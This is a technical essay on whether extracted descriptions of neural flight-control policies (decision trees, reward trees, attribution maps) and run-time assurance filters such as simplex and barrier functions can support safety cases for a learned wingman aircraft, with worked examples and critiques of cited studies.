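A phase portrait is a map of behaviour whose axes are two state variables and whose arrows show how the closed loop moves from each state. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, coloured phase portraits to show how strongly one of the network's neurons responds in each state. They also used decision trees to express each neuron's responses as readable conditions on the state.

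For a policy that balances a pendulum, the axes were the pendulum's angle and its rate of rotation. One neuron gave distinct responses when the pendulum swung clockwise through the lower part of its path and when it neared upright. In a policy for a simulated running robot, a neuron was most active when a foot touched down too early or the robot began to flip forward. A monitor could track that neuron's activity to detect such problems.

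For a wingman, the axes could be the distance and bearing to the slot. Endless circling would appear as a point away from the slot where the arrows have zero length, because the relative position no longer changes. However, this point would appear only if the map included a circling lead, and a two-dimensional map has to hold the other variables fixed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the related limits that their conditions cover a single time step and that people choose the state variables in advance.

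There could also be too much to read. In the running task, the most readable type of network needed about four conditions per neuron. At that rate, the 256 units in the rejoin network's second hidden layer would need about a thousand.

### What good flying looks like

Experienced pilots can often recognise good handling without being able to say what makes it good. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) proposes capturing this knowledge by showing an expert two simulated flights at a time and asking which is better.

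They tested the idea on three tasks for a simulated fast jet: turning onto and following another jet's path, chasing a jet that manoeuvres erratically, and approaching a runway. They call the first a very simple form of formation flight. No pilots took part. A program compared the flights using a scoring formula that the learning system could not see. For the following task, the formula was

−(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × tilt error),

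where closing speed is negative when the jets are getting closer, and tilt error is the angle between the two jets' upward directions.

The system learned a reward tree in several steps:

1. It gave each flight an overall score that agreed as well as possible with the preferences.
2. It divided the possible flight conditions into boxes, using simple rules such as "altitude below 50". Each box received a reward based on the scores of the flights that had spent time there.
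3. It kept adding the rule that most reduced the number of wrongly predicted preferences, then removed rules that contributed little.
4. An agent used the tree as its reward and flew again, which produced new flights to compare.

At each step, the agent used a learned model of the aircraft to plan ten steps ahead and chose the actions that would earn the highest reward from the tree. Unlike the wingman, it had no fixed policy network.

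After 1,000 comparisons over 200 flights, Bewley and colleagues measured how much performance the agent lost by using a learned reward instead of the hidden formula. A loss of 0 means the agent did as well as one with the formula, and 1 means it did no better than random commands. The table gives the median of ten repeats, with a neural network reward for comparison.

| Task | Loss with a neural network reward | Loss with a reward tree |
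|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Using the trees reduced performance slightly, but they had about 20 boxes, few enough for a person to read. Performance remained good until about 20% of the preferences were wrong, which is encouraging for later work with real pilots.

The best tree for the chase task had 17 boxes. It correctly gave a low reward below the minimum altitude of 50, and the team could trace that reward to 49 comparisons in which the evaluator had preferred the flight that stayed higher. But the tree did not contain the ideal distance of 20 from the other jet, since the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3.

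A reward tree describes what the evaluator values rather than what the agent does. The agent flew below the minimum altitude in 8 of 500 flights even though the tree penalised this, and an assessor who read only the tree could not have known this. But the tree can help to reveal a poor objective. The formula for following another aircraft gives its best score at zero distance, so for a real wingman it would reward a collision.

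### The case against a summary

Any summary leaves something out, and for a safety case the omission may be what matters most. Roy and Huang's results show how hard such omissions can be to detect. When they let their program stop after comparing only three rival formulas at a time, it returned 135 wrong formulas in 320 runs across four simulated environments. Sixty random tests of each formula exposed only 3 of the 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. Roy and Huang estimate that each undetected formula misclassified at most 0.2% of random trajectories, so a description of a wingman could seem equally convincing and still be wrong about one flight in 500.

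Explanations may also fail to reveal a badly chosen objective. According to the air traffic case study, if the reward gives too little weight to a rare but critical situation, the agent will make consistent mistakes that explanations alone are unlikely to expose. A policy that is consistently wrong may even be easier to summarise than a correct one whose reasons are complicated.

Good test performance may not show that a learned controller is safe, because a network that handles fifty rejoins sensibly may still circle forever on the next one. Some people would still rely on performance alone. Certified assessors have already graded automated air traffic agents against the standards for human trainees, although these agents used rules or optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. The comparison with people is limited because an assessor can ask a trainee to explain a decision, and knows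 from experience which mistakes trainees tend to make. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* asks whether an agent that performs well should count as safe when its developers can't fully explain its decisions, and leaves the question open.

A complete proof would be a better reason to do without a description, because naming the phases would add nothing to a proof that the wingman always keeps its distance and reaches its slot. A falsification program could also find endless circling without any modes, by searching for flights that miss the 40-second deadline. But it would succeed only if the engineers had allowed the lead to turn, and asking how the Turn in mode could fail to end draws their attention to the lead's turn rate. A description can be useful in this way even if an authority gives it no weight as evidence. As long as the other tests continue, a mistake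 in the description will waste some effort but won't make an unsafe wingman look safe.

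## Can a description extracted from a policy count as evidence?

A mistaken description can do a lot of harm if a developer offers it to an authority as proof that the policy is safe.

### A tempting argument

Because a short set of rules is easier to verify than a network, a developer might extract some from the wingman's network and argue as follows:

1. The rules are safe, because a verifier has proved that a wingman flown by them never comes within 50 metres of its lead.
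2. The rules give the same command as the network in 97% of sampled states.
3. The network is therefore safe.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The 97% is the rules' fidelity, which measures how closely they reproduce the network's commands. The proof applies only to flights in which the rules determine every command. Once the network issues a different command, the wingman may enter a state that the proof does not cover.

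A 100-second rejoin at one command per second gives the description 100 chances to disagree with the policy. If each command has an independent 3% chance of disagreement, the chance of a flight without any is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Real disagreements tend to cluster because successive states are similar, so more flights have none, but the others have several in a row.

Three consecutive disagreements between the extracted rules and the network can be enough to break a separation limit. Suppose a wingman must stay at least 50 metres from its lead. It starts 970 metres behind, closing at 10 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s². Under the rules, it brakes fully from 100 metres and is 50 metres from the lead when their speeds match. The network gives the same commands except at 100, 90 and 80 metres, where it holds the wingman's speed. The wingman then starts braking at 70 metres and ends up 20 metres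 from the lead. It breaks the limit by 30 metres even though the rules and the network give the same command in 97 of the 100 seconds.

An average over states cannot rule this out, because it gives the three seconds that matter the same weight as any other three.

### How VIPER extracts a tree

The most common form for extracted rules is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests (such as "is the separation below 100 metres?") that ends in a command. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER, which later work such as *MAVIPER* (2022) extends to several agents. It works like this:

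1. Fly the trained network, and record each state and the network's command.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Fly the tree, and label each state it reaches with the command that the network would have given there.
4. Add these states to the earlier records, then draw a new training set in which states appear more often if a wrong command there would be costly.
5. Fit a new tree and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

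Step 3 is necessary because a tree trained only on the network's flights has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. A small error can take it to a state the network never visited, where it is likely to make a larger one.

The weight in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a,

where V(s) is the expected return if the network flies on from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the aircraft first takes action a. Suppose the worst command costs 2 points when the wingman is 400 metres away, and 1,000 points when it is 100 metres away and closing fast. The second state then appears 500 times as often in the training set.

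Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an invented task in which the policy with higher fidelity to the expert earns less reward. The expert goes left along a row of states and makes one turn at the end to collect a reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the expert everywhere except at that turn, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the expert almost everywhere, but collects a reward nearly as large at the other end.

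The weighting also makes the trees smaller. On a version of the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and final commands) for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for the same kind of imitation without weights. But the weights come from the reward, so they leave out whatever the reward leaves out. The Norwegian formation reward described earlier has no term for the distance to the lead aircraft, so it gives VIPER no basis for giving near-collisions extra weight.

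### What a proof about the tree covers

A decision tree divides the state space into regions and assigns one command to each, a structure that suits the solvers that verify programs. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong where the player must keep a ball from passing a paddle. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but a solver found a losing game in less than five seconds. In that game, the ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle oscillates and may miss it. Adding one node fixed the fault, and the solver proved that the new tree never loses.

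The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it had others. So neither the tree's fault nor the proof for the repaired tree showed whether the network was safe. A counterexample from a tree is still worth replaying on the network, because if the network fails too, the engineers have found a fault in the network itself.

A proof about a tree can also be narrow. For cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, the 2018 proof covers the first ten time steps and uses a simplified linear model of the motion. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extended the check to 200 steps for three VIPER trees and three directly trained tree-based policies. All six had nearly perfect average scores and passed for ten steps, but none passed for 200. One of the VIPER trees dropped the pole or left the track in only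 12 of 100 million simulated runs, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of finding such a failure.

### Five drones on a grid

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) comes closest to making the tempting argument in full, and tests its weakest step. Five simulated drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets and send each other short coded messages. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one square, so the task has none of the difficulties that underactuation causes.

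Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 pairs of states and actions from 1,000 episodes and fitted a tree to each drone's policy. With a maximum depth of 15 tests, each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and matched the network in 97.9% of 20,000 new cases. With a maximum depth of 20, each had about 4,200 nodes and matched the network in 98.3%. These results relied on 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations matched the network in 78.2% of cases.

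The team then converted the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to satisfy a temporal-logic formula. The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. Its collision probability was 0.3% per episode, below the limit of 1%. One of the two requirements it missed was to capture all three targets in at least half of the episodes.

These results concern a statistical model built from the trees. When the program checks whether two drones collide, it represents their neighbours by movement patterns estimated from another 1,000 episodes. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their estimates err on the safe side. For seven drones, they calculate a worst-case error of 1.68 percentage points from this source and say the total stays below the 1% limit. That cannot be right, because this error alone exceeds the limit.

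They also derive a bound on how much worse the network could be than the tree. The network can have a collision that the tree avoids only if the two disagree at least once, so

P(network collides) ≤ P(tree collides) + Hε,

where H is the number of steps and ε is the share of states in which they disagree. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the second term is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To add no more than one in a billion over 200 steps, the two could disagree in at most five states per trillion. By the earlier 3/n rule, sampling would need about 600 billion states without a disagreement to support that claim.

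In 10,000 simulated episodes, the original networks had a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the 0.3% measured for the tree extracted from them. The simulation is direct evidence about the networks, but the tree does not make that evidence any stronger.

Farooq and Iqbal suggest that the safety results transferred so well partly because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when a drone was within two squares of another. But five drones make 1,000 decisions in a full episode, so there are still about 1.5 close-range disagreements per episode. Most were evidently harmless here, perhaps because these drones, unlike a wingman closing at 10 m/s, can stop on the move after a bad one.

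### Small enough to read

A person can follow any single decision in a tree of 1,800 tests, since it involves at most 15 of them, but would struggle to say what the tree does in general. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that a program verify the full trees and that auditors read parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone decisions. Somebody would then have to show that the selected parts include every dangerous decision.

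Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, argue that a policy has to be compact enough to read and simulate, not just written out explicitly. They simplify an extracted tree one edit at a time, run it again after each edit, and keep the edit only if a statistical test finds that performance has not become unacceptably worse. An auditor can inspect the record of edits. But performance here means task return, which would hardly change if an edit caused one collision in 10,000 rejoins.

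*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gives a firmer guarantee. It shrinks a decision tree while keeping its probability of success within a chosen distance, ε, of the best possible value. In their example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without sliding into an obstacle. An earlier version of the tool needed 33 nodes to represent the best controller. The new version needed 21 with no loss, and five when it was allowed to lose up to 0.001 of the success probability.

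The five-node tree is easy to read. The robot goes up to the top edge, right to the far side, then down. Kinská and colleagues point out that this tree is also slightly more dangerous, because the robot may slide into an obstacle while going up. The permitted loss of 0.001 is a million times the one-in-a-billion target for a catastrophic failure, although the two figures apply to different units of exposure. The guarantee also requires a complete model with a finite number of states, which a rejoin doesn't have.

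### Abrupt commands

An ordinary tree gives one fixed command throughout each region, so its output jumps whenever the vehicle crosses a boundary. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) studied this effect on a simulated inverted pendulum, which is much like cart-pole. The original network could apply any force within a range, but the tree that replaced it was at most seven tests deep and so could produce no more than 128 different forces.

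The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 trials, but it repeatedly reversed the direction of the force, and the pole swung between two angles instead of settling. This chattering could wear out real hardware. An average score would not reveal it, because the reward was one point for every step the pole stayed up.

Al-Tamari and Kadour claim that their results mathematically prove bounded stability, but 50 simulations are not a proof. They also report swings of about 0.5 radians either way, although a trial should have ended when the swing reached 0.209 radians, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. They suggest smoothing the commands with a low-pass filter, but leave this to future work.

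A filter would also delay the response. If a wingman closing at 10 m/s applied its brakes through a filter with a one-second time constant, it would need about 59.5 metres to match speed instead of 50. A proof for the unfiltered tree would therefore not cover the filtered one.

Other methods can soften the jumps. Bastani and colleagues put a linear formula in each region of a cart-pole tree, so the command varied smoothly within it. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts rules for continuous commands using tests that combine several variables, such as distance and closing speed. The rejoin network's output jumps anyway, because the network chooses from sixteen fixed commands.

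### What attribution plots show

Feature attribution describes how much each input contributed to a command, without building a replacement for the policy. One method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a reward fairly among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the predicted command, and averages those changes over all possible orders.

Suppose the predicted braking is 0 when neither input is known, 0.2 when only the distance is known, 0.5 when only the closing speed is known, and 1 when both are known. Distance adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.35. Closing speed adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its share is 0.65. The two shares add up to the full command of 1.

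A thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, applies SHAP to learned controllers that track commanded pitch and roll rates. The conditions include flight near the stall, large sideslip angles, and control surfaces at their limits. Earlier work had found that in normal flight, one type of controller learned linear laws, which make the command proportional to the inputs. The thesis finds that this controller's laws remain nearly linear in the harder conditions, but their slopes keep changing. It compares this to gain scheduling, in which engineers use different controller settings for different flight conditions.

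As with proportional navigation, engineers could measure how closely the controller follows this familiar kind of law. But the plots don't prove that the controller still follows the law between the states analysed.

Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, designed explanations for two groups of users of a system that keeps aircraft apart by changing their speeds. Pilots and air traffic controllers see a small decision tree in real time. Certification agencies get a saliency map, which shows how strongly each input affects the decision in a particular state. To make the map, the program changes the inputs slightly, records the effect on the probability of an action, and fits a straight line. It finds the slopes g that minimise the average of

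[π(a|s) − π(a|s₀) − g·(s − s₀)]²,

where s₀ is the state under study, s is a nearby state, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

These slopes can mislead someone who reads them as reasons. When a wingman is so close to its lead that its policy brakes with near certainty, changing the distance by a few metres makes almost no difference. The slope for distance is then close to zero, and the map shows distance as unimportant even though it is why the wingman is braking.

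Attribution can still expose a fault. The rejoin network receives each aircraft's position separately, but its command should depend only on their relative position. Moving both aircraft a kilometre east should not change the command, so its slopes with respect to their two east-west coordinates should cancel out. If they don't in even one state, the policy is wrongly using absolute position. However many plots show cancelling slopes, they can't prove that the slopes cancel in the states not plotted.

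### Three ways to repair the argument

A developer could use the simple model itself as the controller, so that a proof about the model would also be a proof about the controller. This would also restore some of the value of structural coverage, because each of the tree's final commands could have its own branch of code. The tree's thresholds would still come from training, so reviewers could not trace them to requirements as they could in hand-written code. But they could find and change an individual threshold, as Bastani and colleagues effectively did when they repaired the Pong tree.

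If the network must fly the vehicle itself, the developer can bound how much it differs from the simple policy and treat that difference as a disturbance in the proof. In the earlier one-dimensional rejoin, the simple policy removed a tenth of the wingman's distance from its slot each second, and the proof allowed for disturbances of up to 0.4 metres per step. The same proof covers a network whose correction never differs from the simple policy's by more than 0.3 metres, as long as gusts add no more than 0.1 metres.

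The bound must hold in every relevant state, so finding it still requires verifying the network. This check is easier than a proof about a whole flight because it concerns one command at a time. But a stepwise tree is a poor reference for it. If the tree's aileron command jumps from 2 to 6 degrees at a boundary while the network's changes smoothly, the two commands must differ by at least 2 degrees somewhere near that boundary.

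A bound of this kind doesn't help with a network that chooses between hard left and hard right, because the description and the network can disagree by as much as the controls allow. The developer would have to prove that the two agree exactly in states where a wrong command could be fatal, and show that any command is acceptable elsewhere.

The remaining option is to run the simple model alongside the network and compare their commands in flight. With 97% agreement and one command per second, a monitor would detect a disagreement about every 33 seconds on average, and most would probably not matter. The monitor also couldn't determine which command was right. In the simplified Pong game, it was the network's rather than the tree's.

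The monitor would also have to respond quickly. In the earlier example, the network first differs from the rules at 100 metres. The wingman keeps its 50-metre separation if the rules take over immediately, but after a one-second delay, braking can no longer maintain it. Farooq and Iqbal recommend run-time monitoring to supplement their proofs.

### Is the network needed at all?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable from the start. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. An imperfect match is wrong in some cases, and its users may not know which. She also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful quantities. The rejoin network's inputs (positions, headings and speeds) are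 of this kind.

The usual reply is that a simple model will control the vehicle less well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports that an extracted tree performs poorly when a tree cannot approximate the original policy well. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) trains trees directly, because extracted trees often perform differently from the policies they came from.

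The measured loss in performance is often small. VIPER's trees matched the networks' perfect scores on Pong and cart-pole. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, a loss of about 4%. But that tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read. *ORCAID* reports that its rules can match or improve on the original policy, and suggests that they could replace it. Its tests covered tasks with up to 17 state variables and six action variables.

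*SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports performance comparable to neural networks on robotic manipulation tasks. It uses a decision tree to choose between skills and a separate low-level policy to carry them out. A similar tree for a wingman might decide when to close in and when to slow down, but reading it would not show whether the aircraft brakes hard enough.

A developer can also use a network to find a good tree and deploy only the tree. The tree's fidelity to the network then no longer matters to the safety argument, because the network never controls the vehicle. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a method that trained a tree without first training a network policy. On cart-pole, VIPER scored 200 out of 200, while the other method scored only 104 after 200,000 training runs. Networks may therefore be useful because they are easier to train, even when a much simpler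 policy can do the job.

König and colleagues show how a developer might then make the tree safer. Their method, VESPA, applies the step-by-step reachability calculation described earlier to a trained tree. If some of the reachable states are unsafe, VESPA works backwards to earlier states that led to them. It starts half of the next training episodes from those earlier states, then verifies the new tree and repeats the process.

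They tried this on two standard exercises:

| Exercise | Aim of the proof | Before | After VESPA | After the same process without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Stay safe for 200 steps | 63.8 steps proved on average | At least 92.7 steps | At least 85.2 steps |
| Mountain Car | Reach the goal within 200 steps from every starting position | No tree proved | 53 of 60 runs proved | 46 of 60 runs proved |

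The counterexamples helped, although ordinary further training produced much of the improvement. On cart-pole, the average score also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues think this may be because the extra training episodes ended at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

The verifier proved no cart-pole tree safe for all 200 steps, and it ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs. The three-dimensional rejoin has ten state variables, compared with four for cart-pole. Replacing the wingman's network with a tree would remove the question of how faithfully the tree reproduces the network, but the developer would still need a way to verify the tree over a whole flight.

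## Can a trusted system around the controller carry the safety case?

A developer who cannot verify a network over a whole flight can instead put a simpler, trusted system between the network and the controls, an approach called run-time assurance. The trusted system passes safe commands through and replaces or corrects the others, so the safety argument rests mainly on a part designed to be checkable.

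Fighter pilots already fly with such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Hobbs and colleagues recount that Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

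Auto GCAS works without a model of the pilot's mind. A similar system for the wingman would not depend on the network's 70,152 numbers, so the developer could retrain the network without proving the protection again.

### Switching to a backup controller

The oldest design, called simplex, has an untrusted primary controller, a trusted backup, a monitor and a switch. At each check, the monitor computes whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over at the next check. If not, the switch gives the backup control immediately.

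In the earlier straight-line example, a wingman closing at 10 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² has to start braking when it is at least 100 metres from its lead to stay 50 metres away. If full braking is the backup, a monitor that checks once a second has to switch to it at 110 metres, because the wingman can travel 10 metres between checks.

The monitor can compare the present state with a safe region that engineers computed in advance, or it can simulate the backup manoeuvre from there. The first method is fast in flight, but computing the region becomes intractable for a ten-variable rejoin. The second needs only one simulated path, which must end in a state known to be safe. Its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go.

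The designer must also decide when to return control to the primary controller. If this happens as soon as the state is safe, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the actuators. Auto GCAS therefore holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to show that a simplex system is safe if three conditions hold:

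1. The vehicle starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's test passes or the backup can safely take over.
2. Between checks, the primary controller cannot make the vehicle unsafe, and whenever the monitor's test fails, the backup can still safely take over.
3. Once the backup has taken over, it keeps the vehicle safe.

The network appears in the proof only in the second condition, and only as a limit on how fast the aircraft can move. The proof therefore covers any network, including one that always steers at the lead. The engineer still has to find a monitor and a backup that meet the conditions.

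In one of the team's examples, which resembles the wingman case, a drone follows another in a straight line and brakes if it gets too near. The paper's printed formula for the switching distance appears to contain an error. With the wingman's figures and one check per second, it gives 99.5 metres instead of 110, and the distance shrinks as the checks become less frequent. A wingman that passed the check at 99.6 metres, kept closing for another second and then braked would end up 39.6 metres from its lead. A theorem prover should reject that formula, so the error is probably in the text rather than the proof. But anyone who copied the formula into an aircraft's monitor would lose the safety guarantee.

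In another example, the backup needs room to turn. A fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace, and its backup turns it until it faces the centre, then flies straight. The team reserves a band around the edge whose width is the distance flown between checks plus two turning radii. For the earlier aircraft, which flies at 25 m/s with a turning radius of about 110 metres, one check per second requires a band of 245 metres. The modelled turn starts immediately, so an aircraft that takes three seconds to bank would need another 75 metres.

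### Correcting the command

Simplex replaces the policy's command entirely. A filter instead sends the safe command closest to the one the policy requested. For a single command u, it solves

minimise (u − u_des)², subject to h′ ≥ −γh and −a ≤ u ≤ a,

where u_des is the requested command and a is the actuator limit. The barrier function h is zero or more in a control-invariant set of safe states and negative outside it, h′ is its rate of change, and γ is a gain that the designer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero. A vehicle that starts with h above zero therefore keeps it there.

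For the wingman, let

h = d − 50 − v²/(2a),

which is the margin that would remain after full braking. The distance d falls at the closing speed v, and v changes at the relative acceleration u, which is negative when the wingman slows. This gives

h′ = −v − vu/a,

and the filter's condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

The table gives the highest relative acceleration that the filter allows at a closing speed of 10 m/s:

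| Separation (m) | h (m) | Limit on u with γ = 0.1 per second (m/s²) | Limit on u with γ = 1 per second (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0 | No effective limit |
| 150 | 50 | −0.5 | No effective limit |
| 120 | 20 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 110 | 10 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With a gain of 0.1, a wingman at 200 metres may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 120 metres it must brake at 0.8 m/s² or harder. If the policy already commands braking at 0.9 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged, but if the policy commands constant speed, the filter replaces that with braking at 0.8 m/s².

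The braking term, v²/(2a), is essential in h. Without it, h would be d − 50 and its rate of change would be −v, which does not depend on u, so no command could immediately correct a violation of the condition. The term also ensures that the filter never requires more than full braking while h is zero or more.

The gain determines how early the filter acts. In the earlier four-mode description, the wingman flew at full speed until it was 110 metres from the lead, then braked fully and stopped closing at 60 metres. That approach is safe, and a filter with a gain of 1 would not change it, but a gain of 0.1 would slow the wingman from 200 metres onwards. However, if a policy holds its speed, a filter with a gain of 1 starts to correct it only at 110 metres, one second before full braking becomes necessary, whereas a gain of 0.1 starts ten seconds before.

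The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same choice and ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In 1995, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

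### The protection designed for the learned wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* sets out three layers of protection for the planned Have Leash flight. The first is a filter of the kind just described, which keeps the wingman away from the lead and inside a geofence, a boundary around the permitted airspace. The second is the monitor described earlier, which hands control to the safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds its limits. The third is the safety pilot.

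The filter must work within the monitor's limits. If it turned the vehicle away from the lead and exceeded the load limit, the monitor would switch the filter off in the middle of the avoidance manoeuvre.

The test plan checks the protection separately from the network. The team would first test the filter's collision avoidance, then the geofence, then both together, and only afterwards fly networks trained without and with the filter. Some flights would replace the network with a scripted controller, so that testers know which commands the filter has to correct. The lead could at first be a computer simulation that sends false position reports to the real wingman, so that the filter can be tested without the risk of hitting a real lead aircraft.

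*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) combined a learned policy with such a filter in a laboratory. Quadcopters copied the motion of a small spacecraft that flies around a larger one to inspect 99 points on its surface. The team trained the policy without the filter, using a reward based on points inspected and fuel used but not on safety.

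The filter enforced six barrier functions at once. One, much like the wingman's, limited the closing speed to one from which the spacecraft could still stop in time. The others kept the spacecraft within 1,000 metres of its target, made it slow down as it approached, and limited its speed along each of three axes.

In one simulated test, a controller deliberately flew the spacecraft at its target, and the filter held the spacecraft at the permitted 10 metres. With the learned policy, the filter often enforced the speed limits. This made the orbit slightly smaller and saved fuel, but the spacecraft no longer inspected every point. A filter can therefore prevent a policy from finishing its task. A wingman, for example, might circle or hang back without ever reaching its slot.

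### How standards treat the protection

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this approach. The 2021 edition describes ways to use run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. As Hobbs and colleagues present it, the architecture allows several recovery functions, such as separate ones for avoiding other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. They note that an aircraft may be about to cross several safety boundaries at once, and that how best to design multiple recoveries is still a research question.

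F3269 gives applicants a recognised structure to build on, and NASA's proof provides mathematical conditions for its simplex version. Applicants must still show that their monitor and backup meet those conditions on their aircraft.

The airworthiness criteria for United States military aircraft are in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examined how a network with a barrier-function filter could satisfy them. The criteria in effect rely on evidence about the controller and the vehicle together to establish safety. With a filter, the argument needs less evidence about the controller but also needs evidence about the filter.

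The team reviewed two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires developers to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards. The filter only partly satisfies it, because it covers only the hazards it was built to prevent. A collision filter, for example, provides no evidence that the wingman will avoid its lead's jet wash. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify every function of the system, and the team saw no limitation in using the filter to meet it.

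Their argument calls for 51 pieces of evidence. The evidence for the barrier functions alone includes the authority's approval of each constraint, a table of the largest disturbances, an expert-reviewed mathematical derivation, and simulations of unusual cases. The developer must also show that the filter can satisfy all its barrier functions at the same time, because a wingman could be trapped between its lead and the geofence, as the earlier aircraft was between two others.

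This is a detailed plan for an argument that is not yet finished, and the team did not have time to analyse important sections on systems and control behaviour. It is still the most specific answer to how a learned controller could meet existing rules. It replaces a requirement that nobody knows how to satisfy with a long list of tasks that engineers know how to do.

The US Navy's airworthiness process establishes what a system will do by testing it in all the conditions it may meet. In *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, Costello and Xu propose instead certifying what an autonomous system will not do.

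Their example is aerial refuelling, where an aircraft must place the tip of its fuel probe within four inches of the centre of a coupler that trails behind a tanker. The learned controller may fly only while the probe tip stays inside a defined envelope. If the tip is about to leave, a predictable controller takes the aircraft back to a point 5 to 20 feet behind the coupler. They report that experts from the military, NASA and industry considered this a likely way to clear a limited envelope, but they say that emergencies, hardware faults, sensor limitations and cyber intrusion still need evaluation.

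### Limiting the policy in advance

A designer can also restrict what the policy may do from the start, so that less depends on catching a bad command in time.

Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, give a network bounded authority alongside a conventional controller to recover a simulated F-18 from a spin. The throttle is fixed, leaving only the elevator, ailerons and rudder, so the aircraft is underactuated. The network supplies the main command, scaled by an authority factor, and a sliding-mode controller corrects it.

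Sliding-mode control uses a quantity s that is zero when the aircraft is moving as intended. In its simplest form, the controller always pushes s towards zero with strength k. If the network's errors and all other disturbances together push s away from zero with strength at most δ, and k is larger than δ, then s reaches zero within |s₀|/(k − δ) seconds, where s₀ is its starting value.

In 1,000 simulated recoveries from random starting conditions, the combined controller consistently reached the target attitude with a small error. However, the guarantee needs a value for δ before flight. One line of code can limit the size of any network's command, but limiting δ also requires knowledge of how the aircraft responds. This is hard to get in a spin, where small control movements can cause large motions about several axes. Sayyed and Sinha assume a bound on δ and suggest that later designs could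 estimate it in flight.

Giving the network bounded authority also reduces the performance the trusted controller can rely on. Suppose the network can add up to 0.4 m/s² to the wingman's relative acceleration, and the trusted controller can brake at 1 m/s². If the network's full output opposes the braking, only 0.6 m/s² remains, and a wingman closing at 10 m/s must start braking at 133 metres instead of 100.

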